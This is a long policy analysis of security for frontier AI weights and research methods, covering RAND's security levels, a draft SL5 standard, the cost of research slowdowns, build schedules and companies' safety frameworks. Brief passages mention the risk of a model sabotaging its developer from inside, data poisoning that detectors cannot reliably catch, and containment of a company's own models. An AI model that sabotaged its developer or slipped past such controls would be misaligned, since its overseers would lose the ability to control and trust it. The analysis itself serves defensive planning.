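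The October update is more optimistic than the May update because Anthropic now plans to run inference systems, which use finished models to answer queries, in isolated environments "in the near future". The update includes no such plan for research. This difference makes sense because inference can use the same approved software every day, while researchers constantly change their code. Nevo similarly proposes that the first secure pilot facilities run finished models and leave large-scale training for later.

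### What a slowdown does to a lead

Without a measured figure, the 10 percent slowdown used here is an assumption. If security slows research by that much for a year, the company does in 52 weeks what would otherwise have taken about 47, and ends the year 5.2 weeks behind.

A company might make up some of that lost time by using more computing power. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that between 2012 and 2023 better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that pace, about 11 percent more computing power would offset 5.2 weeks of lost algorithmic progress. For a $2 billion model, the extra chips would cost roughly $110 million to $150 million, if the company could get them.

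How much five weeks matters depends on the size of the lead, which can only be estimated roughly. *Sovereign by necessity* says a determined state can always build "last year's model", a rule of thumb that implies a lead of about a year. *AI Security Priorities (2026)*, a research agenda, warns that stolen weights could erase "potentially years" of advantage. One American company's lead over another may be much shorter. The table shows how much of its lead a company would lose in a year-long slowdown if its rival kept the pace the company would otherwise have had.

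| Lead at the start | 10% slowdown | 25% slowdown | 50% slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 40% of the lead | All of it | All of it, and 3 months behind |
| 6 months | 20% | 50% | All of it |
| 12 months | 10% | 25% | 50% |

People who fear that heavy security would mean giving up the lead have a stronger case towards the top right of the table. A company with a three-month lead and a 25 percent slowdown would be level with its rival within a year. If the rival were also less careful, the world's most capable model would then belong to a company that protected it poorly. A permanent slowdown is worse still, and even at 10 percent it would use up a three-month lead in two and a half years.

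The opposing view is that a single theft can wipe out an unprotected lead. Suppose a company is six months ahead, and strong security slows its research by 10 percent but cuts the chance of theft to 5 percent a year. Over a year, the slowdown reduces the lead from 26 weeks to 20.8, and the remaining risk of theft reduces the expected lead to about 19.8. Without the security, the company can expect to keep more than that only if the chance of theft is below 24 percent. The break-even point is about 15 percent for a one-year lead and 43 percent for a three-month lead, so the companies furthest ahead have the most reason to accept a slowdown. Given how many serious operations RAND thinks each leading state can mount in a year, a 24 percent risk seems plausible for a company at SL3.

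The result depends heavily on how well the security works. If it only cut the chance of theft from 60 to 50 percent, the company with a six-month lead would break even, and any larger slowdown would leave it worse off. The calculation also overstates what a single theft achieves, because the thief would still need the chips and skills to build the next model, but an intruder who stayed hidden could take each new model as it appeared. Counting weeks leaves out misuse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that malicious users of a stolen model would face none of the legal, commercial or reputational pressures that restrain its developer.

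Experts are less divided over the facts than these two positions suggest. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that people on both sides generally accepted that strong security was necessary and expensive. They disagreed about whether it was worth the expense at a particular company, and a published result from Anthropic's tests would help most with that question. The effect of slower research also depends on whether competitors slow down too. If every American company slowed down by the same 10 percent, none would lose ground to another, but the country would lose about five weeks a year of its lead over foreign rivals.

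## The order in which protections should be built

The controls that slow researchers down the most can be quick to build. A company could ban interactive coding on its most sensitive machines in a day, while a vetting programme takes far longer to set up and barely affects researchers' daily work. The total burden of strong security therefore depends partly on the order in which controls are introduced. In most cases, companies should begin with useful controls that add little burden, start early on those that take a long time to build, and delay disruptive ones until a model requires them.

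The rules sometimes conflict. An air-gapped research network is slow to build and disruptive to use, so a company should start building it early and move its researchers onto it late. Cutting the number of people who can copy the weights costs little money, but it stops legitimate work unless the people who lose that access get another way to use the model.

### Cheap and useful measures

In 2024 RAND listed eight security measures as urgent priorities for frontier AI companies. It judged most of them feasible within about a year for a company that prioritized them.

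| Priority measure | What the company does | Where it sits on RAND's scale |
|---|---|---|
| Security plan | Works out how a thief could reach the weights and plans defences against each route | All levels |
| Centralised weights | Keeps every copy on a few monitored systems | SL2 to SL3 |
| Fewer people with access | Removes permission from staff who don't need it | SL3 |
| Hardened interfaces | Lets staff use the model through software that makes copying hard | SL3 |
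| Insider-threat programme | Watches for employees who might steal or help a thief | SL3 |
| Defence in depth | Adds layers, so that one failure does not expose the weights | SL3 and above |
| Advanced red-teaming | Pays skilled outsiders to attack the company as a real adversary would | SL3 and above |
| Confidential computing | Shields the weights while a chip is using them | SL4 |

The list is close to a summary of SL3, and some items on it depend on others. RAND calls centralising the weights a prerequisite for many other controls, because a company cannot monitor or restrict a copy it has lost track of. Hardened interfaces should come before the cut in access, so that employees who can no longer copy the weights can keep working with them. If 200 employees can copy the weights and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of stealing them or helping someone who does, the chance of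 at least one theft is about 18 percent a year. With 30 such employees, it is about 3 percent. An elite red team is most useful after the company has closed the gaps it already knows about, since otherwise the team will spend its time rediscovering them.

The evidence that these eight measures are the most useful is expert opinion, and the experts were divided on this. RAND found that they agreed more on which controls belong at each level than on which ones improve security most. There were two exceptions. Many experts independently stressed sound basic infrastructure, which lets a security team see and control its own systems, and they overwhelmingly backed confidential computing as the next strategic step.

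Confidential computing is also the hardest of the eight. In mid-2024, RAND described it as not ready for production use. Commercial chips now offer versions of it, but the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* lists gaps in them. For example, the protection on Nvidia's Blackwell chips relies partly on the server's main processor, and commercial suppliers do not claim that their versions stop an attacker who physically tampers with the hardware. A company can switch on the current version now and press suppliers for a stronger one in a later chip.

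RAND estimated that most of the priority measures, which would bring a company much of the way to SL3, would take about a year. For defences against the most capable attackers, it suggested five years as an example. SL4 presumably falls somewhere in between, though RAND's summary gave no separate time for each security level. Both estimates depend on companies making the effort. About two and a half years after RAND published the list of measures, outside reviewers still placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3.

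RAND also said companies should soon begin three slower projects. One was to physically limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold weights. Another was to build a device that stores weights and answers queries without ever releasing the weights, much as banks and others use sealed hardware modules for cryptographic keys. The third was to build completely isolated networks for training and research. If these projects take about five years, work begun in 2024 would finish around 2029.

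### What the SL5 standard contains

The first version of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, which an industry task force released as a draft in March 2026, deals almost entirely with long-lead requirements, measures that a company must start years before it needs them. It aims for companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to do so. The six-month limit gives a practical test for long-lead requirements. Anything that takes much longer than six months has to be largely finished before the company decides.

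The draft is an overlay, a set of additions to an existing standard. That standard is NIST SP 800-53, a catalogue of security and privacy controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Many controls have blanks for each organisation to fill in. One requires a diverse set of technologies for certain components but leaves it to the organisation to say which. The draft fills in the encryption devices on links between sites, which is where its two-supplier rule comes from. Companies that already use the catalogue can see what is new without rereading the rest.

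The overlay covers 43 controls in ten of the catalogue's families:

| Family | Controls |
|---|---|
| System and communications protection | 11 |
| Supply chain risk management | 9 |
| System and services acquisition | 5 |
| System and information integrity | 5 |
| Access control | 4 |
| Physical and environmental protection | 3 |
| Personnel security | 3 |
| Configuration management | 1 |
| Identification and authentication | 1 |
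| Programme management | 1 |

The count overstates how much is new, because for ten of the controls the added guidance mostly refers companies to another NIST document on supply chains. It also leaves out building secure rooms, which is some of the most expensive work. The catalogue has no direct equivalent to the rules for this, so the draft sets them out separately.

A company that met all 43 controls in the draft would still not be at SL5, because the finished standard will build on Impact Level 6, a US Defense Department baseline, and the mapping between the two does not exist yet. Under the draft, each company also decides which models are dangerous or valuable enough to need SL5 protection. A regulator who adopted the draft would have to take that decision away from the companies or accept their judgement.

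The draft groups its requirements into five streams, each with at least one large question still open.

| Stream | Main requirement | Open question |
|---|---|---|
| Network | An air-gapped network, with the weights in isolated enclaves inside it | Can links between distant sites withstand a top state attacker? |
| Physical | Rooms built to the rules of US intelligence agencies | How much assurance is there if a company approves its own rooms? |
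| Machine | Chips that hide the weights even from the server they sit in | Will such chips be available in time? |
| Personnel | Five sensitivity levels, with stricter vetting and monitoring at each | Can private vetting be good enough without government help? |
| Supply chain | Checks on suppliers, components and incoming data | Can anyone reliably detect poisoned data? |

Unlike RAND's 2024 scale, the draft aims to protect models from tampering and disruption as well as theft. It is weakest on tampering because, by its own account, the best available detectors cannot stop a sophisticated attacker from slipping malicious content into training data. *AI Integrity* (2026) proposes that NIST develop voluntary standards for this problem in stages, adding protections against ordinary state operations before those against a state's top-priority ones.

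### Four long-lead requirements

**Secure buildings.** The physical protections for a secure room are much easier to put into a new building than to add to a finished one. The walls, floor and ceiling must form a continuous barrier, and pipes and air ducts must not weaken it. Besides the radio shielding, the room needs soundproofing and a filtered power supply. The draft bans windows unless a safety code requires them. Guards must answer an alarm within five minutes if protected material is in the open, or 15 minutes if it is locked away. Traffic from the weight enclaves that leaves the secure area must run through hardened conduits or alarmed cables, even when it is encrypted. Government secure rooms need this only for unencrypted traffic.

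A company should choose among the intelligence agencies' rules according to the threats it wants to guard against. One that wants only to stop the theft of weights and encryption keys needs a different set of rules from one that also wants to prevent sabotage, protect research methods or contain its own models. A company must therefore decide what it is protecting before an architect can finish the plans.

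**Chips with built-in protection.** AI accelerators, the chips that train and run models, normally trust the server that controls them, so an intruder who takes over the server may be able to read the weights. The draft requires an accelerator that can block the server from accessing its memory. The accelerator must also encrypt its links to other accelerators, run only signed code and carry a secret identity key from the factory. It may erase its data if someone tampers with it. Chip makers have to include these features before tapeout, when the finished design goes to the factory, so a company that asks for them too late has to wait for another generation of chips.

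Even such a chip could leak data if an attacker combined individually permitted operations in a harmful sequence. Chip makers could block this by having the chip check the order of its tasks, as a 2024 research design called Ascend-CC does. Alternatively, an AI company could run only bundles of operations that it has already verified as safe. This makes its software more complicated, but the company can start without waiting for a chip maker.

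**Trusted staff.** The draft assigns every job a sensitivity level from 1 to 5, and people at level 5 act as custodians of the weights. Keeping two custodians in each secure area around the clock takes more than eight full-time staff. A company with three such areas would therefore need at least 26 custodians, before allowing for holidays or sick leave.

Before a company can vet employees, it has to create an organisation in which security, legal and personnel staff work together on vetting and monitoring. It also has to find out what the law allows. The draft leaves open whether the required monitoring is feasible in states with strict privacy laws, such as California and Illinois, and how to screen foreign citizens to an equivalent standard. Most leading US AI companies are based in California and recruit worldwide, so these questions affect a large part of their workforce.

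**Encrypted links between sites.** Each encryption device must pass the third of four levels in a US government testing scheme for cryptographic equipment. Two devices sit one behind the other on each link, so an attacker has to defeat both. If an attacker has a 5 percent chance of knowing a usable flaw in each device, and the flaws are unrelated, the chance of knowing one in both is 0.25 percent. Two identical devices would share the same flaw and leave the risk at 5 percent. Government agencies and their contractors can buy stronger equipment certified by the National Security Agency (NSA), but the draft does not settle whether SL5 needs it. A company that wants this equipment would first have to arrange access with the government.

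### Scheduling backwards

The latest safe starting date for a protection is the date the company needs it minus the time the work will take. If a company needs a facility in January 2029, and building and approving it takes 30 months, work must start by July 2026. The draft says that some of this work takes years but gives no durations for individual items, so the times below are assumptions.

| Requirement | Assumed time | Latest start for January 2029 |
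|---|---|---|
| Chips with new security features | 36 months | January 2026 |
| Secure facility | 30 months | July 2026 |
| Vetting programme and first custodians | 18 months | July 2027 |
| Encrypted links | 12 months | January 2028 |

On these assumptions, two of the four starting dates have already passed. A company that began its facility in January 2027 would finish in July 2029, six months late. The required starting dates could be even earlier, because the table treats each job as separate. If the company needs another six months to install chips in the finished building and rehearse the work, the building must be ready by July 2028. Construction would have had to start in January 2026, two months before the task force released its draft.

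A company that is already late could convert an existing secure building, or open a small facility for running finished models and add space for training later. It can also divide the project into stages. Suppose site selection and design take eight of the 30 months and 5 percent of a $1 billion budget. For $50 million, the company could save eight months later and still cancel if the threat turned out to be smaller than it feared. It should start this stage early even if it isn't sure it will ever build.

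Some of the draft's open questions need answers before construction begins, including whether a weight enclave needs its own rack, room or building, and whether separate secure areas may share power, cooling and fire suppression. Mistakes on these points would be built into the structure. The exact cap on data leaving an enclave can wait much longer, provided the hardware lets the company adjust it. The question of whether links between distant sites can be trusted is harder to postpone, because without trusted links a company may have to train each model at one site, which would need to be much larger. If the experts cannot settle that question in time, the company could buy a site with room to expand.

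### Keeping disruptive measures in reserve

Nevo recommends that a national effort to reach SL5 aim mainly for optionality, the ability to raise security quickly later without using every protection now. Companies and the government would develop the tools first and decide later whether to deploy them and whether to make them compulsory.

Delaying the full restrictions can save a lot of research time. Suppose SL5 slows research by 10 percent and a company needs it in January 2029. If the company adopted it in January 2027, it would lose about ten weeks of progress before it needed the protection. If it prepared in the background and worked under the full restrictions only from July 2028, it would lose less than three weeks, plus the time its engineers spent preparing.

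This plan requires six months' warning. If a company learns only after training that a model is more dangerous than expected, it would have to hold the model under weaker protection while it switched to SL5. At a 24 percent annual risk of theft, the break-even figure for a company with a six-month lead, the model would have about a 13 percent chance of being stolen during those six months. As a partial remedy, Nevo suggests that small pilot facilities, built to test SL5 technology, could house such models in an emergency. The company could then secure one dangerous model without first moving all its research.

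Waiting is also a poor choice for any protection that cannot undo earlier damage. An air gap built in 2029 does not remove a spy hired in 2027, a tampered component already in a server, or poisoned data already in a trained model. Spies often stay hidden for years, so some may already be inside when the company improves its security. Vetting and supplier checks should therefore start early, even though they are a burden. Screening for poisoned data is less reliable, but the draft includes a cheap precaution. The company records which version of a detector checked each batch of data, so it can check old batches again when detectors improve.

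Critics can also object that a capability nobody uses may not work when the company needs it. Research software changes every week, so code that ran in an isolated network last year may no longer run there. Guards and custodians forget procedures, and a building designed for one generation of chips may lack the power or cooling for the next. If switching to SL5 depends on ten independent systems and each has a 95 percent chance of working the first time, the chance that all ten work is about 60 percent. Raising each to 99 percent would increase it to about 90 percent.

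The usual answer is to practise. Nevo wants the pilot facilities to handle real work for government customers, which would train staff and expose design faults before anyone built at full scale. Nevo also proposes quarterly "live-fire" exercises, in which the NSA, the CIA and US Cyber Command would attack important AI systems using undisclosed software flaws, break-ins and deception. These exercises would test whether the defences stop an attacker, but not whether researchers can still do their jobs with the defences in place. To find that out, a company would also need to run its own experiments under SL5 conditions, as Anthropic has begun to do on a small scale.

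Practice uses up part of the time that optionality saves. A week-long drill every quarter takes nearly 8 percent of a participant's working year, almost as much as the assumed slowdown from SL5. If only a tenth of the researchers took part each time, the company would lose less than 1 percent of its researchers' working time. The drills could rotate through the teams so that each had some experience before a real switch.

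A company that is able to adopt SL5 might still not do so. The competitive pressure that leads companies to underinvest in security will still exist when they have to decide, and the model in question may be the most valuable one they have ever made. Years of preparation would make SL5 easier to adopt, but the company could also cite them as a reason to wait another month. Preparation therefore needs to be paired with a trigger for adoption that the company cannot easily postpone.

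### Why research methods need a different order

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues applied RAND's approach to what they call algorithmic insights, the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better. Their July 2026 study identifies 44 ways to obtain such insights, compared with 38 for weights, and defines five insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5) against the same five classes of attacker. It leaves each company to decide which insights to protect and from whom, then describes the security the company would probably need. AI 2027's *Security Forecast* had already split RAND's scale into separate levels for weights and research secrets.

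Weights are easier to protect than research methods because they are large and a company can keep them in a few places. Research methods are spread across code, documents, chat messages and the memories of many employees. Under the SL5 draft's limit on outgoing data, a cap of 5.5 gigabytes a day would stretch a theft of the weights over a year, but a ten-kilobyte description of a training method would get through in about a sixth of a second. An employee could also memorise the description and leave with it.

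The attackers differ too. In the 2024 study of weights, RAND's experts gave amateurs little chance of bribing an employee. In the newer study, participants rated human sources and other non-technical routes highly feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs. An attacker may not need to bribe anyone, because employees give away methods by accident in casual conversations and conference talks.

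A company can aim for different security levels for its weights and its methods. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a company that protects its weights at level 4 and its methods at level 2 because it thinks an attacker is more likely to want the weights. The reverse makes less sense because weights can reveal some of the methods behind them, so protecting a method also requires adequate protection for the models that use it.

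The study's first two levels are ordinary good practice. Companies can probably begin work now on ISL3, which adds formal labels for sensitive information, divided networks, an insider-threat programme and supplier checks. ISL4 and ISL5 require isolated facilities and government-standard vetting, and companies may need government help with some of these measures. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues advise any company that might eventually need the top levels to plan its buildings, personnel programmes and supplier checks now.

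Compartments, which divide up who knows what, are their central measure. Suppose 500 researchers all know ten valuable methods, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of leaking what they know. The chance of a leak is about 39 percent a year, and a leak could expose all ten methods. If each method were known only to a separate group of 50, the chance of a leak somewhere would still be about 39 percent, but each leak would expose only one method, and the chance of any particular method leaking would fall to about 5 percent.

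This measure is disruptive, and a company cannot wait until it is needed, because it cannot make 500 people forget what they already know. The company could start with new projects and leave older, widely known methods alone. Most of the researchers' work would stay the same at first, and the protected share would grow as new methods replaced old ones. The company would also have to use more than the SL5 draft's sensitivity levels, which depend on access to models and critical infrastructure. Under those levels, a researcher who knows the best training methods but never works with the weights could receive a low rating and light vetting.

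## Company promises tied to model capabilities

Most frontier AI companies have tied stronger security to capability thresholds in their safety frameworks. Anthropic published the first such framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund from the research organisation GovAI.

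### How a threshold triggers an upgrade

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), since replaced, sets out the whole mechanism. The company first checked whether a new model was "notably more capable" than the last one it had tested thoroughly. One sign was a gain equal to a fourfold increase in effective compute, which counts better algorithms as well as more computing power. Even without such a gain, Anthropic had to test again once six months of fine-tuning and similar improvements had built up.

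Anthropic aimed to finish the thorough tests within about a month. It ran them on versions of the model without safety training, because a thief could remove that training. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, then decided whether the model was clearly below each threshold. If they could not show that it was, they had to treat the model as having crossed the threshold, which triggered the upgrade.

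A model over the threshold needed the matching security standard. If Anthropic did not yet meet that standard, it could use a quicker measure that gave the same assurance, such as keeping the weights on a small isolated network. If it could do neither, it promised to delete the weights. It would also pause training any model at least as capable.

Even careful testing may not settle how dangerous a model is. Anthropic (2026), announcing the third version of its policy, describes a "zone of ambiguity" around biological weapons. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results remained ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available before such studies could finish.

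A threshold also gives too little warning unless it is set far below the dangerous level. Suppose the length of task a model can complete doubles every four months, and a secure facility takes 30 months to build. Task length would grow about 180-fold during construction. If models became dangerous when they could complete a project that takes a skilled person a year, or about 2,000 hours, building would have to start when they could complete only an 11-hour task. Few people would see the need at that point. If the doubling time then fell to two months, the same threshold would give only 15 months' warning.

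Anthropic's first policy called for a sixfold buffer in effective compute between its tests and the threshold. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, a rate Anthropic has used as an example, that buffer gives about ten months' warning. The company dropped the sixfold figure in October 2024 because it could not yet predict with confidence how large the buffer should be.

### Calendar dates and internal use as triggers

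A rule could instead require SL4 from a fixed date, such as January 2029. Architects and chip suppliers could plan around the date, and nobody could dispute whether it had arrived. But the date would be based on a forecast of when models will become dangerous. If a dangerous model appeared in January 2028, it would have weaker protection for a year. If none appeared until January 2031, the company would have worked under heavy restrictions for two years unnecessarily.

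Internal use is a more direct trigger. The company would need the protection in place before its own staff or AI agents start working with a model, whereas a rule tied to public release would not require it until later. If a company starts using a model internally in April and releases it in September, the 24 percent annual risk of theft used earlier implies about an 11 percent chance that someone steals the model before a release-based rule takes effect.

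A trigger based on internal use still comes too late to prevent some thefts, because the weights exist throughout training and a nearly finished model is worth stealing. The company also decides what counts as use, so it could describe a month of productive research as testing.

| Trigger | If models improve faster than expected | If the company uses a model before release |
|---|---|---|
| Capability threshold | A model crosses between tests, or before slow protections are ready | Works only if the company tests its internal models and their variants |
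| Calendar date | A dangerous model arrives before the date | Works only if the rule covers internal models |
| Internal use | The company has a finished model that it must leave idle or use in breach of the rule | Covers the period of use but misses theft during training |

Because these triggers have different weaknesses, a company could combine them. A calendar date suits construction, which has to start before anyone can test the model that will need the building. A threshold suits controls that a company can switch on quickly but would rather not use before it has to. A ban on unprotected internal use could cover a model that arrives before either trigger takes effect.

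Anthropic's current policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), covers internal use of models mainly by requiring reports. The company has 30 days to publish a risk analysis after it determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds than any model it has publicly analysed. It does not have to raise its security before staff use the model.

### ASL-3 and the insiders it left out

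Anthropic called its early standards AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, which are separate from RAND's security levels. ASL-3 security was meant to protect against criminal gangs, terrorists, corporate spies, ordinary employees and state hackers who use broad, untargeted techniques. It was not meant to protect against state programmes that target Anthropic specifically, or the roughly ten other groups with comparable resources. Models needed ASL-3 once they could significantly help someone with a basic science degree to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic expected 5 to 10 percent of its employees to work on the standard.

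In October 2024, Anthropic published a fairly concrete list of planned ASL-3 controls, which it described as non-binding. It intended to grant access to weights only temporarily and with a colleague's approval, plant fake weights as bait for intruders, and sweep its offices for listening devices.

On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard. Until then, the standard had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Version 2.2 excluded every "sophisticated" insider, defined as anyone who had standing access to systems that process the weights or could request temporary access. ASL-3 therefore no longer covered theft by the people best placed to steal a model, whereas RAND's SL3 does. Eight days later, Anthropic activated ASL-3 with the release of Claude Opus 4.

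Anthropic gave a reason for each of the two thresholds that called for ASL-3 security. For the weapons threshold, it thought the main danger was that many people would get an unguarded model, more likely through a jailbreak (a prompt that defeats the safeguards) than through theft. It added that few employees could steal the weights. For the AI research threshold, it was more worried about a model sabotaging the company from inside.

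The argument about weapons is incomplete because one thief could publish the weights and give everyone a model without safeguards at once. Having few of those employees reduces the risk, but it also makes them cheaper to monitor. Anthropic did not say that it changed the standard because it could not meet the old one, but the timing makes that explanation plausible.

The deadline also led Anthropic to improve its protections. The company says the policy pushed it to develop better filters for dangerous content, and that it put ASL-3 into practice on its own at a reasonable cost. But the firm promise may also have given the company a reason to shrink the standard.

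### Protection near SL4 becomes a recommendation

Version 2.2 included a promise that was much harder to keep. A model that could dramatically accelerate AI progress would need at least ASL-4 security, which was supposed to prevent theft by states. Anthropic never defined ASL-4 in detail, but Williams and Freund treat it as the counterpart of RAND's SL4.

Version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company still promises at least ASL-3 protection for models that could help with weapons. Security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" now appears only among the industry recommendations. That recommendation covers models that could replace world-class specialists in designing new chemical or biological weapons, and models that automate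 or dramatically accelerate research.

Even that recommendation is flexible, because the right level of security depends on which capable attackers remain outside a credible safety regime. Developers inside such a regime would not have to protect their model weights from one another, so an international agreement could reduce the security each company needs.

Anthropic's original policy let it relax its restrictions in an extreme emergency, and the second version also let it do so whenever a rival was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, notes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic could always revise its commitments, although readers easily got the impression that it had bound itself. As Williams and Freund describe it, the real change is that Anthropic used to start from strong protections that it could lower if rivals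 did less, and now starts from weaker ones that it will raise if rivals do more or if it has a clear lead.

Anthropic had revised the policy four more times by July 2026. Version 3.4 was still the newest when Anthropic last updated its policy page, on 2 December.

### Two thresholds reached in 2026

Version 3.4 gives two ways to cross the threshold for automated research. Anthropic's models could become able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. Or the company could observe or expect a doubling in the pace of AI progress, plausibly caused in large part by automation and likely to lead to further acceleration. A doubling means two years of normal progress in one, so if effective compute normally grows ninefold a year, it would have to grow 81-fold in a year.

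The July revision clarified that the overall pace of progress has to rise for the threshold to be met. If a chip shortage would have cut annual growth from ninefold to threefold, but AI systems doing research kept it at ninefold, AI would have doubled the pace (ninefold growth is threefold growth twice over). The threshold would still not be met, because progress was no faster than before. Anthropic's reason for requiring a rise is that the existing trend might continue without accelerating. The distinction matters less for security, because a state that stole the model would get the same help with its own research in either case.

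In August 2026 Anthropic reported that progress had accelerated by less than a factor of two. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, saw the unredacted report and calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures, according to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026). The measurements are too uncertain to distinguish 1.97 from 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the July models were low but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

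Anthropic's filings with the US financial regulator show how quickly its view changed. On 26 October it warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. A week later it added that this had already happened. On 10 November it announced that it had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. The day before, it had published its assessment of its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, which it did not think met the threshold by itself. As Zinner points out, both statements can be true, but outsiders cannot check the announcement because Anthropic has kept its forecasts confidential.

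Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy would have required at least ASL-4 security for a model at a closely related threshold. Version 3.4 instead calls for ambitious security research, central records of AI development, tests of the models' behaviour, better internal attempts to defeat the company's safeguards, and an externally reviewed risk report. None of these steps specifies an attacker that the company must be able to stop. Anthropic now recommends security near SL4 for the industry, while outside reviewers put its own security at or just below SL3. The company told investors it was still "evaluating the implications".

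OpenAI reached a threshold of its own two months earlier. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, from 18 August, describes preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might be "Critical" for cybersecurity. By 1 September OpenAI had decided that it was. Astra would be of obvious use to a hostile state because, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the rating means that with suitable tools the model can find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance.

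Only weeks passed between the first signs and the decision, which is far too little time to meet any requirement that takes long preparation. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20 percent. OpenAI was also revising its framework as Astra approached the threshold.

### What Anthropic promises if rivals act

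Version 3.4 includes three commitments that depend on the position of Anthropic's competitors. Two of them concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automated research.

If Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow, it promises to require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development and release until it has that argument or loses its significant lead. A three-month lead would therefore give it enough time to tighten access to the weights, but only a tenth of the time needed for a 30-month building project. Clear evidence about rivals' unreleased models will also be hard to get, and OpenAI and Google are close behind or level with Anthropic on most public measures.

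A different commitment applies if every competitor that has highly capable models, or soon will, can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk. Anthropic will then match or exceed their protection, and will delay its own models until it does. This is the strongest of the three promises, but it does not take effect if even one rival fails to meet the condition. If four such rivals each had an independent 70 percent chance of meeting it, all four would do so only 24 percent of the time. Anthropic would also need strong evidence about their security, and the companies do not currently publish enough.

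The wording could also produce a stalemate if rivals copied it. If two companies each promise to adopt strong protection once the other has it, neither has to act first. An agreement to adopt the same measures on the same date, with a way to verify compliance, would avoid this.

The remaining commitment needs only one competitor to act. If Anthropic has strong evidence that a rival has introduced a significantly better safeguard, and Anthropic could do the same at similar or lower cost, it will make "a significant effort" to match it. Anthropic does not promise to delay any models in the meantime. The commitment could spread inexpensive controls, such as better software for handling model weights. It would do less for secure buildings, because a rival that already has a suitable site or government help may pay much less than Anthropic would for the same protection.

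Anthropic remains free to slow down in other circumstances, as version 3.1 made explicit. The training delay Anthropic announced in November 2026 was a voluntary slowdown of this kind.

### The roadmap's record

Anthropic describes the dated items on its public roadmap as goals rather than hard commitments, and says it will openly grade itself on them. It says it will try not to make a goal easier just because it cannot achieve it.

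| Security goal | Target date | Result by 19 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Start one to three ambitious research projects | 1 April 2026 | Met, with two projects |
| First phase of the isolated research environment | 15 May 2026, later 30 September | Moved, then "broadly achieved" without a focus on physical security |
| Prototype that checks which weights produced an answer | 30 September 2026 | Met |
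| Central records of critical AI development, which AI searches for threats | 1 January 2027 | Open |
| Broad hardening of internal systems | 1 July 2027 | Open, with two areas added |

Anthropic's prototype for checking answers could reveal that someone had swapped or altered a model. While developing it, the company began signing all text its models exchange with its internal systems. This completed a useful defence against tampering and exposed one rare but harmless fault.

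Anthropic did not drop any security goal outright, but several ideas from its original list of research projects, reproduced in *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, have no public goals of their own. They include a study of whether confidential computing could cover all stages of model research, a trial of continuous staff vetting, and a plan to identify and protect the company's most valuable research methods. Delay on the last two can do damage that later controls cannot undo.

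Anthropic had different results with its goals outside security. It finished an automated system for finding jailbreaks almost three months early. In all 24 comparisons, the system equalled or beat the best human submission, and it took one to two days instead of weeks or months. The company retired another goal, on keeping its models' behaviour in line with its published principles, 18 days after the deadline. It had completed parts of the work but had tested its methods less extensively than it planned. These cases suggest that Anthropic is quickest at projects that are mainly software and that its own models can help with, unlike building secure facilities or vetting staff, which meet neither condition.

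Anthropic's hardening goal is the one that matters most for moving beyond SL3. Anthropic describes it as a large effort to protect its internal systems against attempts to compromise its weights and training. In October the company expanded the goal to cover the security of its data centres and underlying computing platforms, including the data centres' physical security, because it is building more of its own facilities. So not all of its changes to its goals have weakened them.

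Anthropic aims to complete "a strong majority" of a list of improvements, but it also says that security depends on the weakest link. If the list had 20 items and the company finished 16, an attacker could look for a way through the other four. Overlapping defences would reduce that danger, but the company would meet its goal even if those four items were the most important ones.

When Anthropic wrote the roadmap in February, it thought models might automate or dramatically accelerate top-level research as early as the start of 2027, and it expected to have accomplished most of its goals by then. Progress was faster than it expected, and it declared the threshold met in November 2026, nearly eight months before the calendar date set for the hardening goal.

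### How other companies' promises compare

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework uses RAND's levels directly. It recommends SL3 for models that substantially speed up AI research and SL4 for those that could fully automate it. It also states that the whole field would have to adopt SL4, and Anthropic took a similar position five months later.

OpenAI's April 2025 framework requires safeguards and security controls before release for models with "High" capability, and during development as well for those with "Critical" capability. Meta's February 2025 framework promises to stop developing a model that would uniquely enable a catastrophic attack, and to limit access to a few experts. It promises protection against theft only as far as is technically feasible and commercially practicable. In August 2025, xAI said its security could stop a motivated thief without state backing,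 but it did not promise stronger security for more capable models.

| Company and version | Threshold | Security | Firmness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Help with known types of chemical or biological weapons | At least ASL-3 | Company plan, whatever rivals do |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Automated or dramatically faster research | Roughly SL4 | Recommendation to the industry |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Substantially faster AI research | SL3 | Recommendation |
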